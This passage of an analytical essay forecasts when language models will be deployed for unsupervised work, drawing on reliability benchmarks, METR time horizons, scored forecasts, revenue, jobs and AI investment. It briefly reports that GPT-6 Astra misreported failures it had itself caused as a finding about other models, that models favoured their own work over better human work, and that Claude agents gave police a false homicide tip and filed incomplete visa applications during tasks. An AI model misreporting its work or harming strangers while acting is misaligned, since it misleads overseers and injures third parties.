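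Regulation also affects the two technologies differently. Driverless taxis need a permit to operate in many places, but people can draft emails with a language model without one. The analogy with cars is much closer in professions such as medicine, where regulation matters more and approval can add years to deployment.

A language model can also be useful without finishing the job. A person can complete a report that a model has mostly written, but a taxi that stops partway to the airport is little help to its passenger. Tesla's supervised driving software is useful even though it needs a driver's attention, but its popularity did not bring unsupervised driving by the dates Musk promised. Strong sales of AI assistants may likewise be weak evidence of when agents will work alone.

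Driving is also a single job with a very high threshold for deployment, while language models do thousands of jobs whose thresholds differ. As a model improves, it becomes good enough for a few more jobs at a time. A useful forecast of when language models will be deployed therefore has to specify the task and the amount of supervision.

Finally, the right time to deploy depends on who bears the harm from errors. A car's mistakes can injure pedestrians who never agreed to take part. Someone who uses a model to draft a letter bears most of the risk and can decide whether to take it. But companies may deploy a model too early if other people bear the harm. Suppose an error does $1,000 of harm but costs the company only $100. With V = $10 and c = $1, the company would profit at a success rate of 92%, but society as a whole would lose until the rate reached 99.1%. Liability laws can raise the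 company's threshold by making it pay for more of the harm.

### How reliable are the models?

A model can answer almost every easy question correctly and still be inconsistent. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 groups of four, each with an original question and three variations on it (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

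The five best models got 96% to 98% of answers right on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and the variations. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%. Among all 18 models, the gap between solving a group at least once and solving it consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

Random errors alone could produce much of this drop. A model that is right 97% of the time has only an 89% chance of giving four correct answers in a row. Misreading images caused 73% of the wrong answers, so a company could avoid many failures by using the models only for text. Kelly and colleagues dropped any original question that all five earlier models answered correctly on all four tries, so the results probably understate how reliable the models are on easy questions in general.

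A model is less dangerous if it declines to answer questions it can't answer correctly. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often models guess on such questions instead. In autumn 2026 the rate was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, both at their maximum effort settings, but only 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

This difference can decide whether a model is worth using. Suppose two models each answer 60% of a company's questions correctly, a correct answer is worth $10, a wrong one costs $100, and each use costs $1. If one model guesses wrongly on 59% of the remaining questions, it gets 23.6% of all questions wrong and loses the company an average of $18.60 per question. If the other guesses wrongly on 4% of them, it gets 1.6% of all questions wrong and earns the company an average of $3.40 per question. A test that counted only correct answers would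 give both models the same score.

### Tests on real work

Short questions can't show whether a model could do somebody's job. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI gave six models 11 realistic tasks based on its own work, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Graders judged the work by the standards Epoch applies to its employees.

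In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the two leading models met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye warn that this doesn't mean the work is 65% automated, since the models may have met the easier requirements. Epoch would have rejected or revised every output if a person had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, 22% of the runs returned nothing because GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, and it then reported those failures as an important finding about the models.

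Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models in November. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met the employee standard. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although they scored about the same on Epoch's index of ordinary benchmarks. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre. The models also preferred their own output to better work by people, so having a model check its own work would be a poor substitute for human review.

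These scores fit the threshold argument. A model can go from meeting 40% of the requirements to meeting 80% and still be unable to do any job alone, then suddenly take over a task. Epoch had already removed a basic chart-making task from the October test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

### Time horizons at higher success rates

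METR's time horizons measure how long a task a model can handle. As foxphilip explains in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, researchers time skilled people on various tasks, estimate how a model's chance of success changes with task length, and find the length at which that chance equals a chosen rate, usually 50%. At the 50% rate, a five-hour horizon means the model succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person five hours, not that it can work reliably for five hours.

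In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the longest time horizon of any public model on tasks with checkable answers at 27 hours. The horizon has been doubling about every 3.6 months.

Horizons are much shorter at higher success rates. In 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success but only 25 minutes at 80%, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). We can estimate horizons at higher rates by assuming that the odds of success fall by the same proportion, here about 43%, each time the task doubles in length. The table applies the same pattern to a model with a 27-hour horizon. Only the 50% figures and GPT-5's 80% figure are METR's estimates.

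| Success rate | GPT-5 | Model with a 27-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes | 27 hours |
| 80% | 25 minutes | 5 hours |
| 99% | 30 seconds | 6 minutes |
| 99.9% | 2 seconds | 20 seconds |

The bottom rows are rough, because measuring a 99.9% success rate takes thousands of attempts and some failures may be unrelated to task length. But they show how a model can complete half of a set of multi-day tasks and still be unsuitable for doing a ten-minute task unattended.

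The horizons are also uncertain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few very long tasks, and researchers had often guessed how long people would need for them. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that errors in the human times could plausibly move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. At the current rate, a factor of 2.3 is about four months of progress, so this uncertainty makes little difference to a forecast several years ahead.

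Whether the trend applies to ordinary work matters more. METR also asked models to design new evaluations, a task that requires judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, although Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" and models a year earlier had been clearly below it. OpenAI likewise found that its models did worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks.

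The writer and investor Ramez Naam has tried to measure this gap with data from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. He estimates that the 80%-success horizon for real work is about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI (Faisal, 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*). Extrapolating from METR's chart gives horizons 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. If those ratios stay the same, real work is about a year and a half behind the chart.

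These figures allow a rough check on Karpathy's estimate of a decade. Suppose a dependable agent is one that completes a one-hour task 99.9% of the time. If the pattern in the table holds and horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, models will reach that level on checkable tasks in early 2029 and on real work in the second half of 2030, about five years after Karpathy's interview. But Cotra notes that horizons doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025. If horizons on real work grow at about that slower pace, doubling every seven months, the date moves to early 2034, close to what Karpathy expected.

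## How have forecasts of language model deployment turned out so far?

Language models reached commercial deployment years ago, so recent forecasts are about how capable the models will become, how widely people will use them and how much work they will do unsupervised. Most forecasters underestimated the models' capabilities and revenue, but company leaders have tended to expect changes in ordinary work too soon.

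### Todd's scoring of 18 months of forecasts

In October, the writer Benjamin Todd graded a year and a half of AI forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). He found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also expected too little. Company leaders were mostly too optimistic, but only slightly. By Todd's rule of thumb, what they said would happen in six months took six to 18 months. That is one to three times as long as they predicted, fairly close to the first driverless taxi services, which took 1.2 to nearly four times as long as predicted.

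Todd used a non-random selection of forecasts: his own from March and August 2025, questions from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel (which he had joined), a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, and *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI progress becomes extremely fast within a few years. The table separates forecasts about what the models can do from those about their use.

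| Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **Capability** | | |
| Todd | 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd | 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Most forecasters | A three-hour time horizon at 80% success by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| AI researchers (median) | AI solves a major open mathematical problem in about 2054 | September 2026 |
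| **Deployment** | | |
| Superforecasters | $90 billion in annualised revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Todd | $225 billion for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 | About $131 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic by November |
| *AI 2027* | $38 billion for the largest AI company in September 2026 | About $65 billion |
| Most forecasters | AI assists 4% of work by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
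| Most forecasters | No large effect on GDP or employment yet | Correct so far |

Nearly all the capability forecasts were too low, but they are not independent evidence. Todd says that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the previous year's faster progress would last, and that he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. Anyone who did the same would have guessed too low on every test.

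Forecasters in another survey did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median answers with results at the end of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. For OSWorld, a test of computer use, the median was 60% and the result was 72.6%. The largest error was on a hacking test, where the median was 20 points too low. "Almost everyone underestimated it" is therefore too strong a description of forecasts for 2025, though the surprises in mathematics the following year were very large.

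The deployment forecasts missed in both directions. Todd greatly underestimated test results but probably overestimated revenue. *AI 2027* made the opposite errors. Todd puts overall progress at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, yet the largest AI company was earning 1.7 times what the scenario projected. Even a forecaster who knew exactly how good the models would be could have been far off on revenue.

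### The revenue forecasts

Annualised revenue, or run rate, is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. A company that earns $5 billion in a month has a run rate of $60 billion, even if it earned far less in earlier months.

*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts OpenAI's revenue run rate at over $40 billion in August 2026 and Anthropic's at a reported $65 billion at the end of July. Their combined run rate had grown from $30 billion to $105 billion since the start of the year, after more than quadrupling in 2025. It is extremely rare, according to You and Bye, for a technology company with more than $1 billion in revenue even to double that revenue in a year.

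Growth has been slower since August. Anthropic's annualized revenue had reached $81 billion by the end of October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). OpenAI's was about $50 billion at the end of November, no higher than two months earlier, and its quarter was running nearly 20% below its projections, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). The two companies' total of $131 billion is 25% above August's. At that pace, revenue would grow about 2.4-fold in a year, whereas it more than quadrupled in 2025. Anthropic also warns in its filing that its growth may slow sharply, according to Ehsan's *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (2026).

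Superforecasters were too low on revenue, but it isn't obvious that Todd did better. If OpenAI stays flat and Anthropic keeps growing as it did from July to October, the two will end the year at about $144 billion. That would be 1.6 times the superforecasters' figure, and Todd's figure would be 1.6 times that. (Todd's forecast was for "frontier revenue", which may include other companies, in which case his error is smaller.)

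Revenue forecasts are harder to score than they look because published revenue figures can be wrong. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, puts OpenAI's run rate in October at $50 billion, while earlier reports had implied about $70 billion. A forecast that OpenAI would pass $60 billion by September could have resolved "yes" based on press reports and "no" based on the company's books. This problem doesn't affect the superforecasters' $90 billion forecast, because You and Bye's total used the lower figure for OpenAI.

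### What company leaders said about work

Company leaders have also made forecasts about work. The table gives four of the best known.

| Who and when | Claim | Due | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI, January 2025 | "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" and materially change what companies produce | End of 2025 | Companies were using coding agents; little sign of a material change in output |
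| Dario Amodei, Anthropic, March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code within three to six months, and perhaps "essentially all of the code" within 12 | September 2025 and March 2026 | True or nearly true at some AI companies, but not in general |
| Dario Amodei, May 2025 | AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years | May 2030 | Not yet due |
| Sam Altman, July 2025 | Customer support jobs "totally gone" | No date | Call centre employment is about 5% below its peak |

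Altman's forecast about agents contains two claims, both hedged with "may". One company paying for one agent would satisfy the first, and programmers were paying for coding agents well before the end of 2025. The second, that agents would materially change companies' output, is much harder to satisfy, and the evidence is against it. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), which tracks such claims, cites a study that Ars Technica reported in October 2026. The study found that coding agents led programmers to produce more code without finishing more software, because people still had to review it all. If agents had not materially changed output in software by then, they probably had not done so across companies in general a year earlier.

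Amodei didn't say whose code he meant. He later said the 90% figure had come true at Anthropic and at some companies it worked with. Alphabet, a fairly fast adopter, told investors in October 2025 that AI was generating nearly half of its code. The forecast was therefore about right for Anthropic but much too early for the industry. By late 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI companies, so for them the forecast came true later than predicted.

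The share of code an agent writes is also a poor measure of how much of a programmer's work it does. Amodei himself said in March 2025 that programmers would still have to specify what the software should do. If a programmer spends 30% of the week typing code and the rest on design, review and meetings, an agent that writes 90% of the code takes over at most 27% of the job.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) cites Amodei's forecast about jobs as one reason for studying young workers. The forecast says only what "could" happen, so it will be hard to score even in 2030, because the outcome not happening wouldn't show that the forecast was wrong. Altman's remark about customer support has no deadline, so it can never be proved wrong. In *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't*, Sellers (2026) contrasts the remark with the Philippines,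 where outsourcing firms were still growing.

### How far deployment has got

Different measures of deployment give very different impressions of how far language models have spread.

| Measure | Most recent figure | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Users | More than a billion people | Late 2026 |
| Revenue | About $131 billion a year for OpenAI and Anthropic | October and November 2026 |
| Firms | Most American firms use AI lightly or not at all | Mid-2026 |
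| Work hours | AI assists 5.7% of American work hours | August 2025 |
| Unsupervised tasks | No reliable count | – |
| Productivity | A small effect at most | 2026 |
| Jobs | No widespread losses, but a 19% shortfall for young workers in exposed occupations | June 2026 |

Counts of users are the least informative measure, because somebody who asks for a recipe once a month counts as much as a programmer who runs agents all day. Counts of firms depend heavily on the wording of the survey question. In late 2025, 88% of organisations in a McKinsey survey said they regularly used AI in at least one part of the business. In a US Census Bureau survey around the same time, only about 10% of firms said they had used AI to produce goods or services in the previous two weeks. The Census Bureau's question was much narrower, and its sample was representative, so it consisted mostly of small firms.

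In their review *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that AI adoption is growing rapidly among consumers and firms, but that most firms use AI "not very intensively or at all". Revenue can still reach record levels if a small number of customers, such as software companies, spend a great deal.

### The share of working time

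The share of work hours is a better measure of scale. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming regularly survey Americans about how much they use generative AI at work. Generative AI assisted 4.1% of all work hours in November 2024 and 5.7% in August 2025. Todd scores the panel against the August figure. The forecasters who expected 4% at the end of 2025 were predicting a level that the country had already reached by November 2024.

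Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite another survey, in which 46% of American adults were using language models at work by mid-2025. If the two surveys are comparable, the average user used AI for about 12% of their working time, or about an hour of an eight-hour day.

The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects AI to assist 18% of American work hours by 2030. That share rose by 1.6 percentage points in the nine months between the two surveys. If it keeps rising by the same number of points, it will reach about 17% by the end of 2030. If it keeps growing by the same percentage, 55% a year, it will reach about 59%. Two surveys are too few to show whether growth is linear or exponential, and exponential growth would have to slow at some point. But the experts' median is closer to the slower projection, and people who assumed slow growth have been wrong about AI several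 times since 2024.

Assisted hours don't measure how closely workers supervise the AI. An hour counts as assisted whether the worker asked one question or left an agent to do everything. The closest equivalent to a count of rides without a safety driver would be an official count of tasks that AI completes with nobody checking, but no such count exists.

### Unsupervised work

Most of the evidence on unsupervised work by language models concerns why people still check it. Models fall short of professional standards on many realistic tasks, and some of their mistakes affect strangers. AI Forecast Ledger describes an Anthropic report on things its Claude models did unintentionally during tests and internal use, including giving police in Philadelphia a false tip about a homicide and submitting incomplete visa applications through a US government website. Anthropic responded by cutting its internal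 tests off from the live internet.

The need to check an agent's work limits how much it can speed up a job. Suppose a team spends 60% of its time writing software and 40% reviewing and testing it. If agents make the writing five times as fast, each piece of work takes 0.6/5 + 0.4 = 52% of the original time, and the team finishes about 1.9 times as much. If the agents' code also takes 50% longer to review and test, each piece takes 72% of the original time, and the team finishes about 1.4 times as much. If the reviewers are separate people who were already busy all day, the team finishes no more than before. This last case is the bottleneck in the Ars Technica report. Hiring reviewers or automating more of the tests would relieve it, so the study doesn't show that the gains are permanently lost.

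### Productivity

If AI were already doing a large share of the economy's work, productivity statistics should show it. Carollo and colleagues find that its effect on overall productivity appears small. American productivity growth has picked up in recent years, but they think the causes mostly predate generative AI.

*America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, is more sceptical. Output per hour grew by about 2.5% in the year to early 2026, but it can rise because workers have more equipment or because firms use their staff and machines more intensively. A measure from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco that removes both effects grew by 0.07%.

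The survey of working hours suggests a small effect. If AI assists 5.7% of hours, and we assume people get 30% more done in those hours, total output per hour rises by about 1.7%. Over the roughly three years since ChatGPT appeared, that is about 0.6% a year, which normal swings in the statistics can easily hide. If AI assisted 18% of hours, the total gain would be 5.4%. Most of it would come between 2025 and 2030, adding about 0.7% a year, which is still not a dramatic acceleration. Agents that did whole jobs would add far more than assistants that speed people up.

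Spending on data centres has raised GDP, but this is not evidence that anyone finds AI useful, because the effect would be the same if the finished data centres stood idle. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) uses the Federal Reserve's economic model to estimate that the construction boom has raised American GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% with the accompanying rise in share prices. The effect is small because about three-quarters of the extra investment is spent on imports. Furman thinks AI has begun to raise productivity slightly, but calls the signs "debatable and not large".

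### Jobs

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, find no widespread job losses in payroll records for millions of Americans. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI is 19% lower than if it had kept pace with their employment in less exposed occupations. The gap was 15% a year earlier. There is no comparable gap among experienced workers. The gap among young workers is mainly due to firms hiring fewer of them rather than dismissing more.

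The 19% is a gap between two groups, not a 19% fall in employment. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of young people fell by about 11% in the exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the less exposed ones. Dividing 0.89 by 1.10 gives 0.81, a gap of 19%. Nearly half of that gap therefore comes from growth in the less exposed occupations.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they can't yet tell how much of the gap AI caused. The gap is largest where AI is used to automate tasks, and it remains when they exclude technology firms or allow for higher interest rates and remote work. But it shrinks when they account for education, and some of the divergence began before generative AI was in wide use. National surveys also show smaller gaps than the payroll data.

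In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) found no significant rise in unemployment among recent graduates in the summer of 2026, relative to either older graduates or young people without degrees. They found the same when they also counted people who wanted a job but were not looking for one. This is compatible with a fall in employment in exposed occupations, because a graduate who fails to get a job as a programmer may take one in a shop instead of becoming unemployed.

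Neither result comes close to Amodei's forecast. If the gap kept widening by about four percentage points a year, it would reach around 36% in May 2030, though that would not mean that 36% of the jobs had been lost. His forecast would come true only with a sharp acceleration, which he expects as the models improve.

Customer support is one occupation in which these forecasts can be tested. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* reports that employment in call centres worldwide is 5.3% below its peak in December 2023. It has fallen year on year in eight consecutive quarters, and the latest fall was the steepest. From 2009 until those falls began, it had never fallen year on year. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. In middle-income countries, call centre employment used to track other office work, but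 since ChatGPT's release it has stalled or fallen while other office work has kept growing.

The Philippines seems to be an exception. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) reports that the country's outsourcing industry employed about 1.9 million people in 2025 and is still expanding. That figure includes programmers, accountants and other staff besides call centre workers, so it doesn't contradict the global decline. The country may also be gaining work that companies are moving from more expensive places. Altman may have been right about the direction, but at the recent pace it would take decades for the jobs to be "totally gone".

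### The claim that 95% of pilots failed

In August 2025, newspapers around the world reported that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots were failing. The figure comes from *The GenAI Divide*, a report published the previous month by Project NANDA, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The group interviewed people at 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences, and reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI projects.

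The 95% figure applies only to tools built for a particular task, such as processing insurance claims. About 60% of organisations had looked into such tools, 20% had run a pilot, and 5% had put one into use with what users or executives considered a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit. The 95% therefore includes the 80% of organisations that never ran a pilot. On these figures, a quarter of the organisations that ran one succeeded, so the failure rate among them was 75%.

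General-purpose chatbots did much better. Around 40% of organisations had put one into use, and staff at more than 90% regularly used personal AI accounts for work. A company would count among the failures in the headline if its custom claims tool never left the pilot stage, even if ChatGPT saved its employees an hour a day.

The sample was also small. If the 5% refers to the 52 organisations interviewed, it represents two or three of them. Three successes in a random sample of 52 would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 16%, and people who attend conferences and agree to an interview are not a random sample. The report describes its figures as only directionally accurate. Project NANDA develops technology for connecting AI agents, and the report recommends tools of that kind as the remedy, so the project had some interest in finding that existing tools fell short.

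A pilot also hasn't necessarily failed if it has no measurable effect on profit within about six months. Waymo's pilot in Phoenix ran for more than three years before it led to a driverless public service. Companies have also spent far more on AI since the report, as OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue has more than quadrupled in under a year. Customers seldom increase their spending this fast on a product that gives 95% of them nothing, though the increase doesn't prove that the tools pay off, because firms may buy them for fear of falling behind. The report's more modest finding, that companies struggle to fit AI into their ways of working, agrees with what Carollo and colleagues found a year later.

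### Do organisations set the pace?

Forecasters disagree about how long the gap between capability and use will last. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they argue that how fast people and organisations change will limit the transformation more than the technology will. For example, AI may find promising drugs much faster, but a clinical trial still takes years. They want to study and reform such obstacles, for instance by asking whether simulations could replace part of a trial, and they criticise people who simply want to preserve existing institutions.

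*AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compared AI to electricity and the internet. Factory owners took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because they first had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers. The essay gives safety as another reason for delay, since organisations are slow to trust new systems where mistakes have serious consequences. Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), adds that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

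The opposing view is that AI, unlike electricity, can do the work of installing itself. A capable agent could read a company's old software, connect itself to it, write the training manual and answer the staff's questions. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that companies would find it laborious to fit early models into their work, and might still be doing so when AI became good enough to join a firm like a remote employee. Use would then jump instead of rising gradually. AI that does research could also improve the models faster than organisations could adapt to any one version.

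Kapoor and colleagues call the extreme form of this view "technological determinism" and say that many AI company leaders hold it. They have in mind Amodei's predictions of a century's progress in a few years, but the description is a little unfair to him. His essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) discusses clinical trials, slow experiments and human institutions at some length, and argues that AI will gradually find ways around them.

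Much of the disagreement is about how much of the delay is technical work. Suppose a hospital group needs five years to adopt a new system, one to connect it to existing software and four for approvals, contracts and retraining. AI that does the connecting ten times as fast cuts the total to 4.1 years. If the technical work takes four years and everything else takes one, the same speedup cuts the total to 1.4 years.

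The two views make different predictions. If organisations set the pace, industries that use the same model should adopt it at very different speeds, with heavily regulated ones last, and a large jump in capability should not produce a matching jump in hours of AI-assisted work or in productivity. If AI shortens the lag between a model's release and its wide use, that lag should fall with each generation, even in hospitals and insurance companies with complicated old systems. Spending on consultants who install software should fall too.

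Some of the evidence so far fits each view. Revenue has grown faster than the comparison with electricity would suggest, but people can buy a chatbot without reorganising anything. Programmers have adopted agents quickly, which is consistent with both views because software firms have few regulators and AI is best at programming. Reviewers can't keep up with the code, which supports Kapoor and colleagues' view. So does their experiment, in which leading agents attempted open-ended AI research and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. But that experiment tested what agents could do in 2026, and the opposing view is about what happens when they can do more. An unregulated office industry other than software, such as market research or translation, would be a better test. If it still used AI for only a tenth of its work two years after agents could do most of it, that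 would be strong evidence that organisations slow deployment.

### Spending on AI, and what a shortfall would do

Companies are building as if use will grow very quickly. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together made over $400 billion in capital investments in 2025, more than four times the roughly $97 billion they made in 2020. Projections for 2026 exceed $800 billion, which would be more than their combined operating cash flow for the first time. Furman estimates that investment in data centres and their equipment in the United States, regardless of who pays, is about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP. That is already more than in the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s.

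Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that about two-thirds of the cost of an AI data centre is computing equipment and the rest is property and power. If the equipment lasts five years, the buildings last twenty, and investors want a 10% return, a rough calculation shows that one year's spending of $800 billion has to bring in about $170 billion a year for the first five years, after electricity and other running costs. That already exceeds the combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic. The comparison is somewhat harsh, because the five companies also use these machines for search, advertising and ordinary cloud services, and sell AI products of their own. But they plan to spend at least as much again next year.

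AI developers have also made large spending commitments. Anthropic has committed $900.9 billion to purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, and expects to incur $451.6 billion of that by the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes. That averages about $108 billion a year, a third more than its current revenue run rate. The commitments will be manageable if Anthropic's revenue doubles next year, but if revenue stops growing, the company will owe more for computing than it earns.

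Commitments like these can leave a developer short of money if its revenue grows somewhat less than expected. Suppose a developer has revenue of $100 billion, expects it to double, and signs contracts for $150 billion of computing. If revenue grows by only half, the contracts use up all of it, leaving nothing for staff or research. The developer then has to raise money, charge customers more or renegotiate the contracts. Each of those would slow deployment, because more expensive models are worth using for fewer tasks and a smaller research budget would delay improvements.

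One company's cutback could affect others through their lenders. As spending outgrows cash flow, companies are turning to leases, joint ventures and private loans. Van Nieuwerburgh warns that these arrangements increase debt, hide some obligations and often depend on a few tenants. If one large tenant cut back, lenders might charge more for every new data centre. Even firms with healthy sales and customers who wanted more AI would then have to wait for computing power.

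What companies had already built would remain after a bust. After the telecommunications crash of 2001, surplus fibre-optic cable made internet traffic cheap for later companies. Unused data centres could likewise make existing models cheaper to run and speed up their spread, but the bust could also delay the more capable models that unsupervised work may need. Chips wear out or become obsolete within a few years, so the cheap capacity would not last as long as the cable did.

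Furman's model suggests that if the construction boom ended and the gains in AI shares disappeared, American growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second, which would not be a recession. The effect on AI itself would be larger and would come later. A data centre takes a year or more to build, so if revenue fell short in 2027, developers would face most of the resulting shortage of data centres in 2028 and 2029, shortly before the date of the experts' forecast of 18% of work hours.
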